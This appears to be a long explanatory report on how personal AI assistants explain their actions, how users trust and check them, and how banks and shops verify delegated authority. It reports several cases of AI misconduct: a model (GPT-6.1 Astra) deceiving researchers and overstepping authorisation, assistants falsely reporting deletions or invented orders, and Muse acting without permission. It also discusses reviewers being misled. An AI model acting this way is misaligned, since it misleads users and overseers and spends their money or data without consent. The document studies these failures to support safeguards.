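This kind of analysis might show that features for the estimate's figure led to "480" in the plumber's payment and that no features related to tax were involved. That would be the causal account the user wants, but it isn't practical yet. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work, while an assistant's context can contain thousands of words of email. The user also can't inspect the internals of a model that runs on a company's servers, so she would have to rely on the provider to do the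 analysis and report it honestly.

It is easier to answer a narrower question, such as whether a model is representing a plumber as a sponsor. A provider could train a small classifier to detect this from the model's internal activity. Detecting it wouldn't prove that sponsorship affected the choice, since a model can represent a fact without using it. To test that, the provider would have to suppress the representation and see whether the assistant chose a different plumber.

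### False reasons without deceit

Claude 3.5 Haiku had no apparent motive to mislead anyone about arithmetic. It had read many human descriptions of addition and produced the standard one. When the user asks about the £480, the assistant likewise writes an explanation e with probability

$$P(e \mid c, a)$$

where c is its context and a is the action it took. "It's tax" is a likely explanation of why a bill is higher than expected, so the model may produce it whatever caused the payment. Training on human approval can add to the problem, because a rater can judge whether a reason sounds convincing but usually can't see whether it is true of the model.

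People do this too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. The models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop were also influenced by where a product appeared, so an assistant might pick the plumber because he was at the top of the page and then, without trying to deceive the user, say it chose him for his reviews.

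A model may have some access to its own workings. In 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, which is too rarely for a user to rely on.

Sometimes the model that answers doesn't have the relevant record. The harness may have shortened the context since the payment, or a sub-agent may have made the payment and reported only that it succeeded. Calling the resulting false reason a lie would be misleading, because the model didn't have the true one. The provider can fix this by giving the model the action log before it answers, but if the model has the record and contradicts it, the provider has to change the model's training.

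### Reports of work that never happened

An assistant that reports a payment it never made is more dangerous than one that gives the wrong reason for a payment. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

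According to TechSpot, Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised actions. The two faults may have the same cause. If training rewards a model for finishing, and the grader relies partly on the model's own message, then claiming to have finished can earn the same reward as finishing. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can detect this kind of regression before release. It also shows that the newer model reported its actions less reliably than GPT-6 Astra, but not that GPT-6 Astra reports its own reliably.

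In August 2025, OpenAI reported finding deception in 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning, both older models, on conversations chosen to represent normal ChatGPT use. Deception included claiming to have completed an unfinished task, but also other behavior, such as being overconfident about an uncertain answer. Most of those conversations didn't involve delegated errands, so neither figure measures how often a dot would falsely report a payment.

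Even a low rate of false reports matters if the user sees only the summaries. Suppose an assistant fails at 5% of errands and reports success in 40% of those failures. Of every 100 errands, it completes 95 and falsely claims to have completed two more. The user then gets 97 "done" messages and can't tell which two are false.

OpenClaw assistants have made false reports about the results of their actions. *Agents of Chaos* describes one case in which someone asked an assistant named Ash to delete a confidential email. Ash had no tool for that, so it reset its own mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's server. Ash may have believed its report, in whatever sense a model believes things, since it could no longer see the email.

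The writer Jason Aten had a different problem with Muse. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* says that Aten was discussing new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column and pointed out a message from his editor. Aten remembered deciding not to let Muse read his messages, and TechRadar reports that Muse "lied about what it did" when he asked about it. The evidence doesn't show that Muse lied, because the part that answered him may not have had information about what another part had read. Either way, Aten got a false answer when he asked the assistant to explain what it had done.

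Muse may also have reported actions that nobody took, if it invented the orders that Meta's employees hadn't placed. Constantin writes that the member of Meta's AI team who blamed Muse's built-in prompts also said the inventions tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. If he was right, Muse made false reports without deceit, because the prompts called for news and the model made some up. A harness could have caught an invented order by checking the log for a matching purchase.

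The same check would help with false claims of success. The harness could display "Paid" only after the bank had accepted the payment, and leave the model to write the rest of the message. The log can't confirm claims such as "I read the contract carefully", but a user should not have to rely on the model's account to know whether her money has moved.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

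An explanation can be faithful and still not help the user if it makes her more confident but no better at judging. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who worked with simpler AI systems on single decisions, not from users of personal assistants.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school logic questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. If the same holds for assistants, a fluent account of why the plumber cost £480 would make the user less likely to look at the invoice. Jenkins and colleagues similarly warn that agents' confident narratives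 can encourage people to defer to them.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several types of explanation in a study of 286 people, some of whom received none. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, did well, while showing people how confident the system was had clear shortcomings. This favours the contrastive answer about Thursday over a message that the assistant is 92% sure of Tuesday.

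In a 2024 study, Jonker, Tielman and colleagues tested whether an AI agent's explanations led to appropriate trust, meaning that people relied on the agent when it was likely to be right and on themselves when it wasn't. The study asked 160 people to estimate the calories in a plate of food with the agent's help. Their trust was appropriate more often when the agent was explicit about possible biases in its data or algorithms than when it described its decision process or was honest about its abilities. Honesty about its abilities did more to build trust and restore it after mistakes. So the explanations that build the most trust may not be the ones that best help people decide when to rely on the agent.

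The effect of explanations on trust can also fade. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2016), Wilson, Stumpf and a colleague measured people's trust repeatedly during a task. Trust rose at first and then returned to its starting level among people who got explanations, while it declined among those who didn't. A single early measurement would have missed that the rise above the starting level was temporary. Assistants are meant for months of use, which a study this short can't represent.

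Explanations seem to reduce errors when they make an AI's suggestions easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five experiments with 731 people in which an AI suggested routes out of a maze. People relied too much on wrong suggestions when checking them took a lot of effort. They did so less when an explanation made a hard maze easier to check, or when they could earn more money by being right.

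A person can easily check a route through the maze by seeing whether it runs into a wall, but many errands are harder to check. The payment is almost as easy. If the assistant shows "£480 paid" next to an image of the invoice with "£430" highlighted, the user can see the mistake in a second without knowing how the model works. The choice of plumber can't be checked against a document in this way. The assistant can show her the quotes it compared and which of them came from sponsors, but she would have to find other plumbers herself to learn whether it had left out a better one.

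## When users trust the assistant and when they check it

A user who checks every quote, email and payment gains little from having an assistant, so she has to accept some of its work without checking it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as letting the assistant pay a bill without reviewing the payment. A user may distrust her assistant and still rely on it when she has no time to do the job herself.

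Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant, and it depends on the task. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as the belief that an AI system will keep a particular contract, meaning something specific that people expect of it. An assistant might be trustworthy for "pay only people on my list" but not for "find me the best plumber". The paper calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the user would trust a less trustworthy system less. If a user trusts an assistant because it writes warmly, her trust is unwarranted even if the assistant is trustworthy.

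Trust is calibrated when users rely on the assistant more for tasks it does more reliably. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of calendar entries and 91% of payments right, but its user believes it gets 95% of both right. Her estimate is correct on average, but she will check calendar entries too often and payments too rarely.

### Too much trust and too little

Before OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails, it had done well on a small test inbox. That was real evidence of its ability, but success on easy work had led Yue to trust it more than it deserved on harder work.

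Users can also make the less dramatic mistake of checking too much. Suppose an assistant once put a dentist's appointment on the wrong day. It now gets 999 entries in 1,000 right, but its user still spends 30 seconds checking each of the ten entries it makes a day. She spends about 30 hours a year to catch three or four mistakes. If a mistake usually leads to just one apologetic phone call, she would do better to stop checking.

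In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Refusing to delegate can also reflect well-calibrated trust. CBS News reports that Hed Kovetz, the security expert who keeps his bank details from Muse and dots, believes technology companies rushed such products to market without enough security. A month later, NebuSec took over a Muse virtual machine, which supports his caution about bank details. The same caution would be excessive for an assistant that only looked up train times.

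### What changes people's trust

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how trust depends on what information an agent has about its user and how much it does on its own. The study randomly assigned 450 people in the United States to nine conditions. Each participant supplied real personal information, and an agent running on GPT-4o mini then spoke for them in a text chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. The information included facts the participant wouldn't want those colleagues or relatives to learn.

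The agent could access everything the participant had supplied, only what they had not marked as private, or nothing. It also had one of three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the participant approved every message. At the middle level, the agent sent its own messages but stopped for approval when a second model detected sensitive information. At the highest level, it sent every message while the participant watched.

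| Change | Privacy concern | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data instead of full access | −2.07 | +0.97 | +0.97 |
| Only non-private data instead of full access | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| Asking when it detects a risk instead of always | −0.79 | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Never asking instead of always | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

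The figures are estimated changes in survey scores. Approving every message did not make participants trust the agent noticeably more than having no say. Participants trusted the agent more when it asked them only about detected risks, and this also reduced the loss of trust that came with giving it full access.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived control. Participants felt more in control when the agent asked selectively than when they approved everything, and they were better at identifying leaks, although the same detector ran in every condition. Selective prompts probably helped because people look closely at a rare prompt, while a prompt on every message becomes routine. Control also mattered in an earlier experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which Dietvorst and his colleagues reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if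 they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Users can feel in control when they aren't. If the detector misses a leak, the agent doesn't ask the user, and she may trust the agent more than she should. The study also took each participant about 15 minutes, so it can't show how trust changes over months of use.

### Why approval prompts wear out

An approval prompt protects the user only if she reads it, understands it and is prepared to refuse. The best data on whether people do this come from coding tools. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

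A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition made people less careful, but more than four in five approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer.

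Users also find ways to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Frustrated users gave it full access, wrote rules that allowed far too much, or approved commands they didn't understand. One settings file let Codex start an unrestricted copy of itself without asking.

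Coders and users of personal assistants differ in what they can check and undo. Anthropic expects most developers to be able to judge a command, but it gave Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, a fixed boundary because many of that product's users can't. A prompt such as "Pay £480 to the plumber?" is much easier to understand than a line of code, but the user can't tell from it that the account number came from a forged invoice. Coders can also usually restore an earlier version of their work, while a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse.

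Yan's experiment with people outside the software industry is closer to household use. Participants who decided on every action caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but they had only 18 decisions to make, and nobody yet knows how they would do after six months.

### Fifty prompts a day

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the user's attention. If an assistant shows n prompts a day, a share h of them are harmful and the user catches a share d of those, the number she lets through in a year is

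$$M = 365\,n\,h\,(1 - d)$$

With 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 harmful, about 18 harmful requests arrive each year. A user who notices half of them lets nine through. The coding study suggests that half may be generous:

| Who checks | Share caught | Harmful actions let through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A user who notices half | 50% | 9 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | 16 |
| The testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 17 |
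| Anthropic's automatic reviewer, on the same commands | 89% | 2 |

The catch rates come from dangerous shell commands, so they only illustrate what might happen with payments and emails.

Making most prompts unnecessary would improve the result. Anthropic cut prompts by 84% when it put Claude Code in a sandbox, where it could work freely on the user's project but had no network access by default. The same cut would leave the user in the example with eight prompts a day. Even if all 18 harmful requests still produced prompts, they would make up one prompt in 160 instead of one in 1,000, and she would have more time to read each one. The cut would probably be smaller for a personal assistant, because much of its work involves contacting other people.

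Anthropic's automatic reviewer is a separate model that checks each action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the acting model's messages or the content that model has read. Persuasive excuses from the acting model and instructions hidden in that content therefore can't directly influence the reviewer. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check uses reasoning to evaluate them.

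The reviewer caught about 83% of actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A personal assistant's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the plumber" as permission to pay him. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 73 a year in the example.

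Adding a human check to the reviewer's made little difference in the test with paid testers. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the reviewer had allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Asking less often

Designers can save prompts for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If a harmful action would lose the user an amount L, and answering a prompt costs her c in time and annoyance, the prompt is worth showing when

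$$h\,d\,L > c$$

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the user notices half of those, a prompt before a £1,000 transfer saves her 50p on average, which may be worth a few seconds. A prompt before a £10 purchase saves half a penny. Unnecessary prompts also reduce d, the share of harmful actions she notices, for the important ones. It is hard to decide which actions matter. Giving a buyer the user's address costs nothing and takes one short message, but the user can't undo it.

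A spending limit works even when she isn't paying attention. If the harness prevents the assistant from spending more than £100 a month, a fraudster who deceives the assistant can take no more than that. The limit has to apply to the monthly total, not to each payment, since otherwise he could split a £480 bill into ten small payments. It doesn't stop the assistant from revealing private information or deleting photographs.

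Users can also review a whole plan at once. Magentic-UI, a research prototype Microsoft released in 2025, shows users a plan they can edit before work starts. They can interrupt the work later, and the system asks for approval again before actions that may be irreversible. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users seem to give plans more thought, though many may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they noticed a danger. Plans are also less useful when the assistant has to change them after reading an unexpected email, or when no software enforces them.

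Delay and undo let the assistant act first and give the user time to object. An email can wait in the outbox for ten minutes, and deleted files can go to a bin that the assistant isn't able to empty. If T is the time she takes to notice a mistake and w is how long she can still reverse it, the share of mistakes she can reverse is

$$P(T \le w)$$

The undo window therefore has to match when she checks the assistant's work. If she reads its report each evening, a ten-minute delay will let her stop almost no payments, but holding them until the next morning gives her a chance to stop every one. Undo doesn't work for secrets, because once the plumber knows that she is in hospital, the assistant can't take that information back.

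An assistant's autonomy can also grow with experience, as Pattie Maes expected of her mail agent in 1994. It might begin by drafting replies, later send them after a delay, and eventually send some kinds immediately. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have moved from approving steps to watching for trouble, which is hard to do when an assistant works overnight.

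Users need a long record of an assistant's work to justify giving it much autonomy. After 100 errands without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 errands without a mistake. The record would have to cover the same kind of task, since a year of correct calendar entries is little evidence that the assistant will handle payments correctly. It also becomes somewhat weaker evidence whenever the provider replaces the model.

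### What dots and Muse ask about

OpenAI combines several of these methods in its dots. Users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. They can write custom rules, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes graded permissions for apps connected to ChatGPT. The user can refuse an action, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account, or in some cases always allow it. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" for actions that need additional safety review. The option for low-risk actions should spare users many permission prompts, but its safety depends on which actions count as low-risk.

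Purchases have stricter rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with something like Face ID or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved the purchase, but it can't show that the user read the total. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a period of time. That would remove many prompts, so much of the protection would have to come from the limit the user set.

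Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions such as emails and purchases, but reports from users suggest that it doesn't always do so. Matt Robb's Muse agreed to sell his keyboard without consulting him. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* adds that the price was bad, and that the buyer drove for half an hour and left with nothing because Muse hadn't told Robb that the buyer had arrived. Muse may not have asked because selling something and giving out anress are neither emails nor purchases. But a Meta employee said Muse had also booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, and that was a purchase.

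Other companies require approval for different actions. Mistral AI's workplace assistant, Work, asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to *Safety and approvals*. At home, a rule that broad would produce a prompt for every calendar entry. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* advises users to write narrow rules, such as one that makes the assistant ask before it sends any external email. It warns against rules like "allow everything in the browser", because websites change.

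### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some systems should not exist, however convenient they are. They describe five levels of autonomy, with each higher level transferring another decision from people to the system. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

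Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with each transfer of control. Language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and one error in a task with many steps can lead to others. People who trust the system too much then give it more to do, which spreads the harm further. A system that can write and run any code might also override the controls that people have placed on it. They accept that autonomy also has benefits, such as helping people with disabilities and saving time, but conclude that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

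The evidence is a review of research and product marketing, with no measured accident rates. The review gives good reasons to expect that more autonomy brings more risk, but it can't show how much more, or whether the last level of autonomy is where the risk becomes unacceptable.

It is also unclear whether today's assistants are semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. Muse writes its own tools, which puts it at the highest of the five levels. But Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and Muse normally runs its code inside a container. By that definition, Muse is semi-autonomous only as long as its code stays inside the container, and NebuSec broke out of it.

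The main argument against constant checking is that it removes the benefit of an assistant and protects the user very little. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions by coding agents at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review, and manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, so users were asked about only three of the 10,000 actions. People who had to answer all 720 requests might well have approved the dangerous ones, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

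This is a strong argument against asking the user about every step, but Mitchell and colleagues don't propose that. A user who sets a spending limit and a list of payees keeps a good deal of control without seeing many prompts. The disagreement is over whether an automatic reviewer can replace the user's consent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer approved commands when testers misled it, and that it might not catch a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. The household equivalent is a first payment to a new plumber, which happens rarely enough for the user to read the prompt properly.

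## Proving the assistant's authority and assigning responsibility

When the user approves a first payment to a new plumber, her bank receives only a request from a piece of software. To decide safely whether to move her money, the bank needs to know which assistant is calling, whom it serves, what that person authorised, and whether the authority is still valid. A shop that receives an order from an assistant needs to know the same things.

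Identity is who or what a party is. Authentication is checking that a party is who it claims to be, and authorisation is permission to do particular things. A bank could be certain that a request came from a user's assistant and still not know whether she wanted it to pay £480.

If an assistant signs in to a bank with a user's password, the bank authenticates the user and doesn't learn that an assistant is involved. The password gives access to the whole account, so it doesn't show what the user authorised the assistant to do. The user can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out anything else that uses it. A credential broker hides the password from the model, but the bank still receives the same password.

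### From a shared password to a delegated token

Many apps avoid passwords by using OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. The user signs in to the calendar service and agrees, and the service issues the app a token with limited permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth fits assistants badly because it assumes that a person consents on the spot and one program then calls one service, whereas an assistant may act hours later and use several services for one errand. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged end up letting the assistant reuse the user's token or giving it a broad, permanent key. Both make it hard to hold anyone accountable for what the assistant did.

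*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the assistant, so that the bank's records show who acted and for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, divides the job among three tokens:

1. The user's ID token comes from the service that already vouches for her when she signs in to websites.
2. The agent-ID token describes the assistant. The assistant's owner controls the keys behind it.
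3. The delegation token lists what the assistant may do on her behalf. She signs it, and it includes an expiry time or an address where a bank can check whether she has revoked it.

The bank checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user token and a valid agent token. It then accepts a request only if

$$\text{signatures valid} \;\land\; t < t_{\text{expiry}} \;\land\; \text{not revoked} \;\land\; a \in S$$

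where t is the current time, a is the requested action and S is the set of actions she has allowed.

An assistant may hand part of the job to another agent, as Muse does with its subagents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, would require the permissions to shrink at each step. If S<sub>0</sub> is what the user allowed and S<sub>k</sub> is what the k-th agent in the chain receives, then

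$$S_k \subseteq S_{k-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_0$$

A subagent that looks for an invoice might receive a token that lets it read the user's mail but not make payments. A thief who stole the token could still read the mail but couldn't use the token to take the user's money.

Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if a user revokes consent partway through a task, another agent may carry on as if she hadn't. Short-lived tokens limit the damage. A service that checks only the expiry time could honour a 15-minute token for up to 15 minutes after she revokes consent, and a 30-day token for up to 30 days.

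Someone has to renew short-lived tokens, and the user may be away from the computer. *AI Identity* describes CIBA, a standard that lets the user approve a request on a different device from the one where it started. An assistant on a cloud computer could therefore ask for approval on the user's phone, but the user would still have to be available to respond.

A token identifies only whoever holds the key. An OpenClaw user can change the model and skills in a few minutes while keeping the same key, so a bank can't tell from the key what software is using it. The OIDC-A proposal allows for attestation, which would help the bank identify the software.

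### A mandate for the plumber's payment

Permission to "make payments" is too broad to show whether the user wanted a particular payment. A mandate is a verifiable statement of what a user has authorised an assistant to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates for purchases. If the user is present, the shop signs the exact items and price, and she signs a "cart mandate" to accept them. If she expects to be away, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. The bank and the card network receive a "payment mandate" showing that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

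Google designed AP2 for shops, but a plumber whose billing software could sign invoices might use something similar. Suppose the user wants his bill paid while she is in hospital:

1. She tells her assistant to pay the plumber when his invoice arrives.
2. The assistant turns this into conditions and shows them to her:

```
payee      plumber (saved account)
maximum    £500
purpose    kitchen repair
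expires    Friday, 18:00
payments   1
```

3. She signs the conditions with a key that stays in her phone. Jenkins and colleagues likewise suggest that sensitive decisions should require authentication instead of a yes-or-no prompt.
4. The invoice arrives with the plumber's signature. The assistant sends it to the bank with the mandate and a payment request.
5. The bank checks both signatures, the payee, the amount, the expiry time and that nobody has used the mandate before. Then it pays.

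Even if the model accepts a forged invoice with a different account number, the bank rejects the payment at the last step because the number doesn't match the saved account. The invoice's signature alone can't provide this protection, because a fraudster can sign with his own key, and somebody has to establish which key belongs to the plumber. If the assistant copies the wrong amount from an old estimate, the bank can catch the error by comparing the request with the signed invoice.

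But suppose the invoice is genuine and the assistant pays the full £480, when the user meant to pay only the £240 due under the quote. Every signature is valid and the amount is under the limit, so the bank can confirm that the mandate permits the payment but not whether the user would want it.

She could add the condition "only what is due now", but someone would have to interpret "due", and the bank has never seen the quote. The assistant also wrote the conditions. Her signature shows that she approved the text on her phone, which may not match what she asked for. In a dispute, the mandate could count against her, as evidence that she agreed to any payment up to £500.

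The card networks concentrate on identifying the assistant. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website. The shop checks the signatures against published keys to tell these agents from malicious bots.

| | Which assistant? | For whom? | What did she authorise? | Does it still hold? |
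|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Unknown | The user, apparently in person | Unknown | Until she changes it |
| Delegated token | Whoever holds the assistant's key | The user named in the token | A list of permitted actions | Until it expires or she revokes it |
| Signed mandate | The agent that presents it | The user who signed it | One purchase, or any that meets her conditions | Until it expires or she has used it up |
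| Card networks' schemes | An agent the network has registered or approved | The cardholder | Use of the card, within any limits set | Until the network or bank suspends it |

Adoption is hard to judge from company announcements. Google named more than 60 supporting organisations when it launched AP2, but the number of supporters doesn't show how many payments carry a mandate. In December 2025, Visa said that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, which is the scale of a trial.

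Standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. The paper, which mainly covered agents that organisations use, asked for comments and set no requirements. For now, a shop may have to support several schemes, and a person who sets up OpenClaw at home may find that no card network has registered her assistant.

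### When the site forbids assistants

When an assistant identifies itself, a shop can turn it away. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. On 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of refusing to operate transparently in Amazon's store. Amazon objected that the assistant shopped without identifying itself as an AI agent, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

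Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that on 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She relied on the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and found that customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

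The appeal depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the process the judges examined. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for what to do next. Only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon. The judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help.

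Because the judges found that Perplexity did not access the site, they did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a site's ban. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability, and that they expressly left other legal claims open. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

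The decision also depends on Comet's design. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result might have been different if Perplexity had more control over the agent or if its servers had contacted Amazon's directly. OpenClaw usually runs on the user's machine, as Comet does. Muse and dots run in the cloud, so the ruling gives Meta and OpenAI less assurance.

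Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No court has made a final decision on the merits.

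Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had earlier said that Muse can't see stored passwords, which partly answers the complaint about credentials.

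Amazon compares assistants to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity says Amazon is trying to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling. Both could be right, since a shop has good reason to want to know when software is using a customer's account, and Amazon loses if an assistant ignores the products it promotes. The judges were largely unpersuaded by Amazon's argument that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer.

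Perplexity's victory may leave its users more exposed to legal claims, because if the user is the one accessing the site, she is also the one who agreed to its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users instead. He says that people can't study the terms of every site before sending an assistant there, but that Amazon had made its wishes clear.

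### Who answers for a wrong payment

Several parties could have contributed to a wrong payment to the plumber:

| Party | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| User | She signed a £500 mandate without reading it |
| Provider | Its harness skipped a required approval |
| Model developer | It knew that the model often misread invoices and didn't warn anyone |
| Tool maker | Its payment tool sent the same request twice |
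| Merchant | The plumber billed her for work that wasn't yet due |
| Bank | It accepted an expired mandate |

Jenkins and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from a mismatch between the roles in existing laws and the way people assemble an assistant, not from a lack of law. The laws impose duties on particular roles, such as the provider of an AI system or the organisation that decides how to use personal data. With OpenClaw, the user chooses the model, installs the skills and runs the software, so she may hold several of these roles without knowing it.

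The same problem weakens the claim that a person oversees the assistant. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for putting things right. A user who learns of a payment the next morning may have none of these. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out what each party controls, what evidence would show its part in a failure, and when a duty to monitor or compensate passes to someone else. For the plumber's payment, the provider might be responsible for turning the user's words into a mandate, and the bank for enforcing it.

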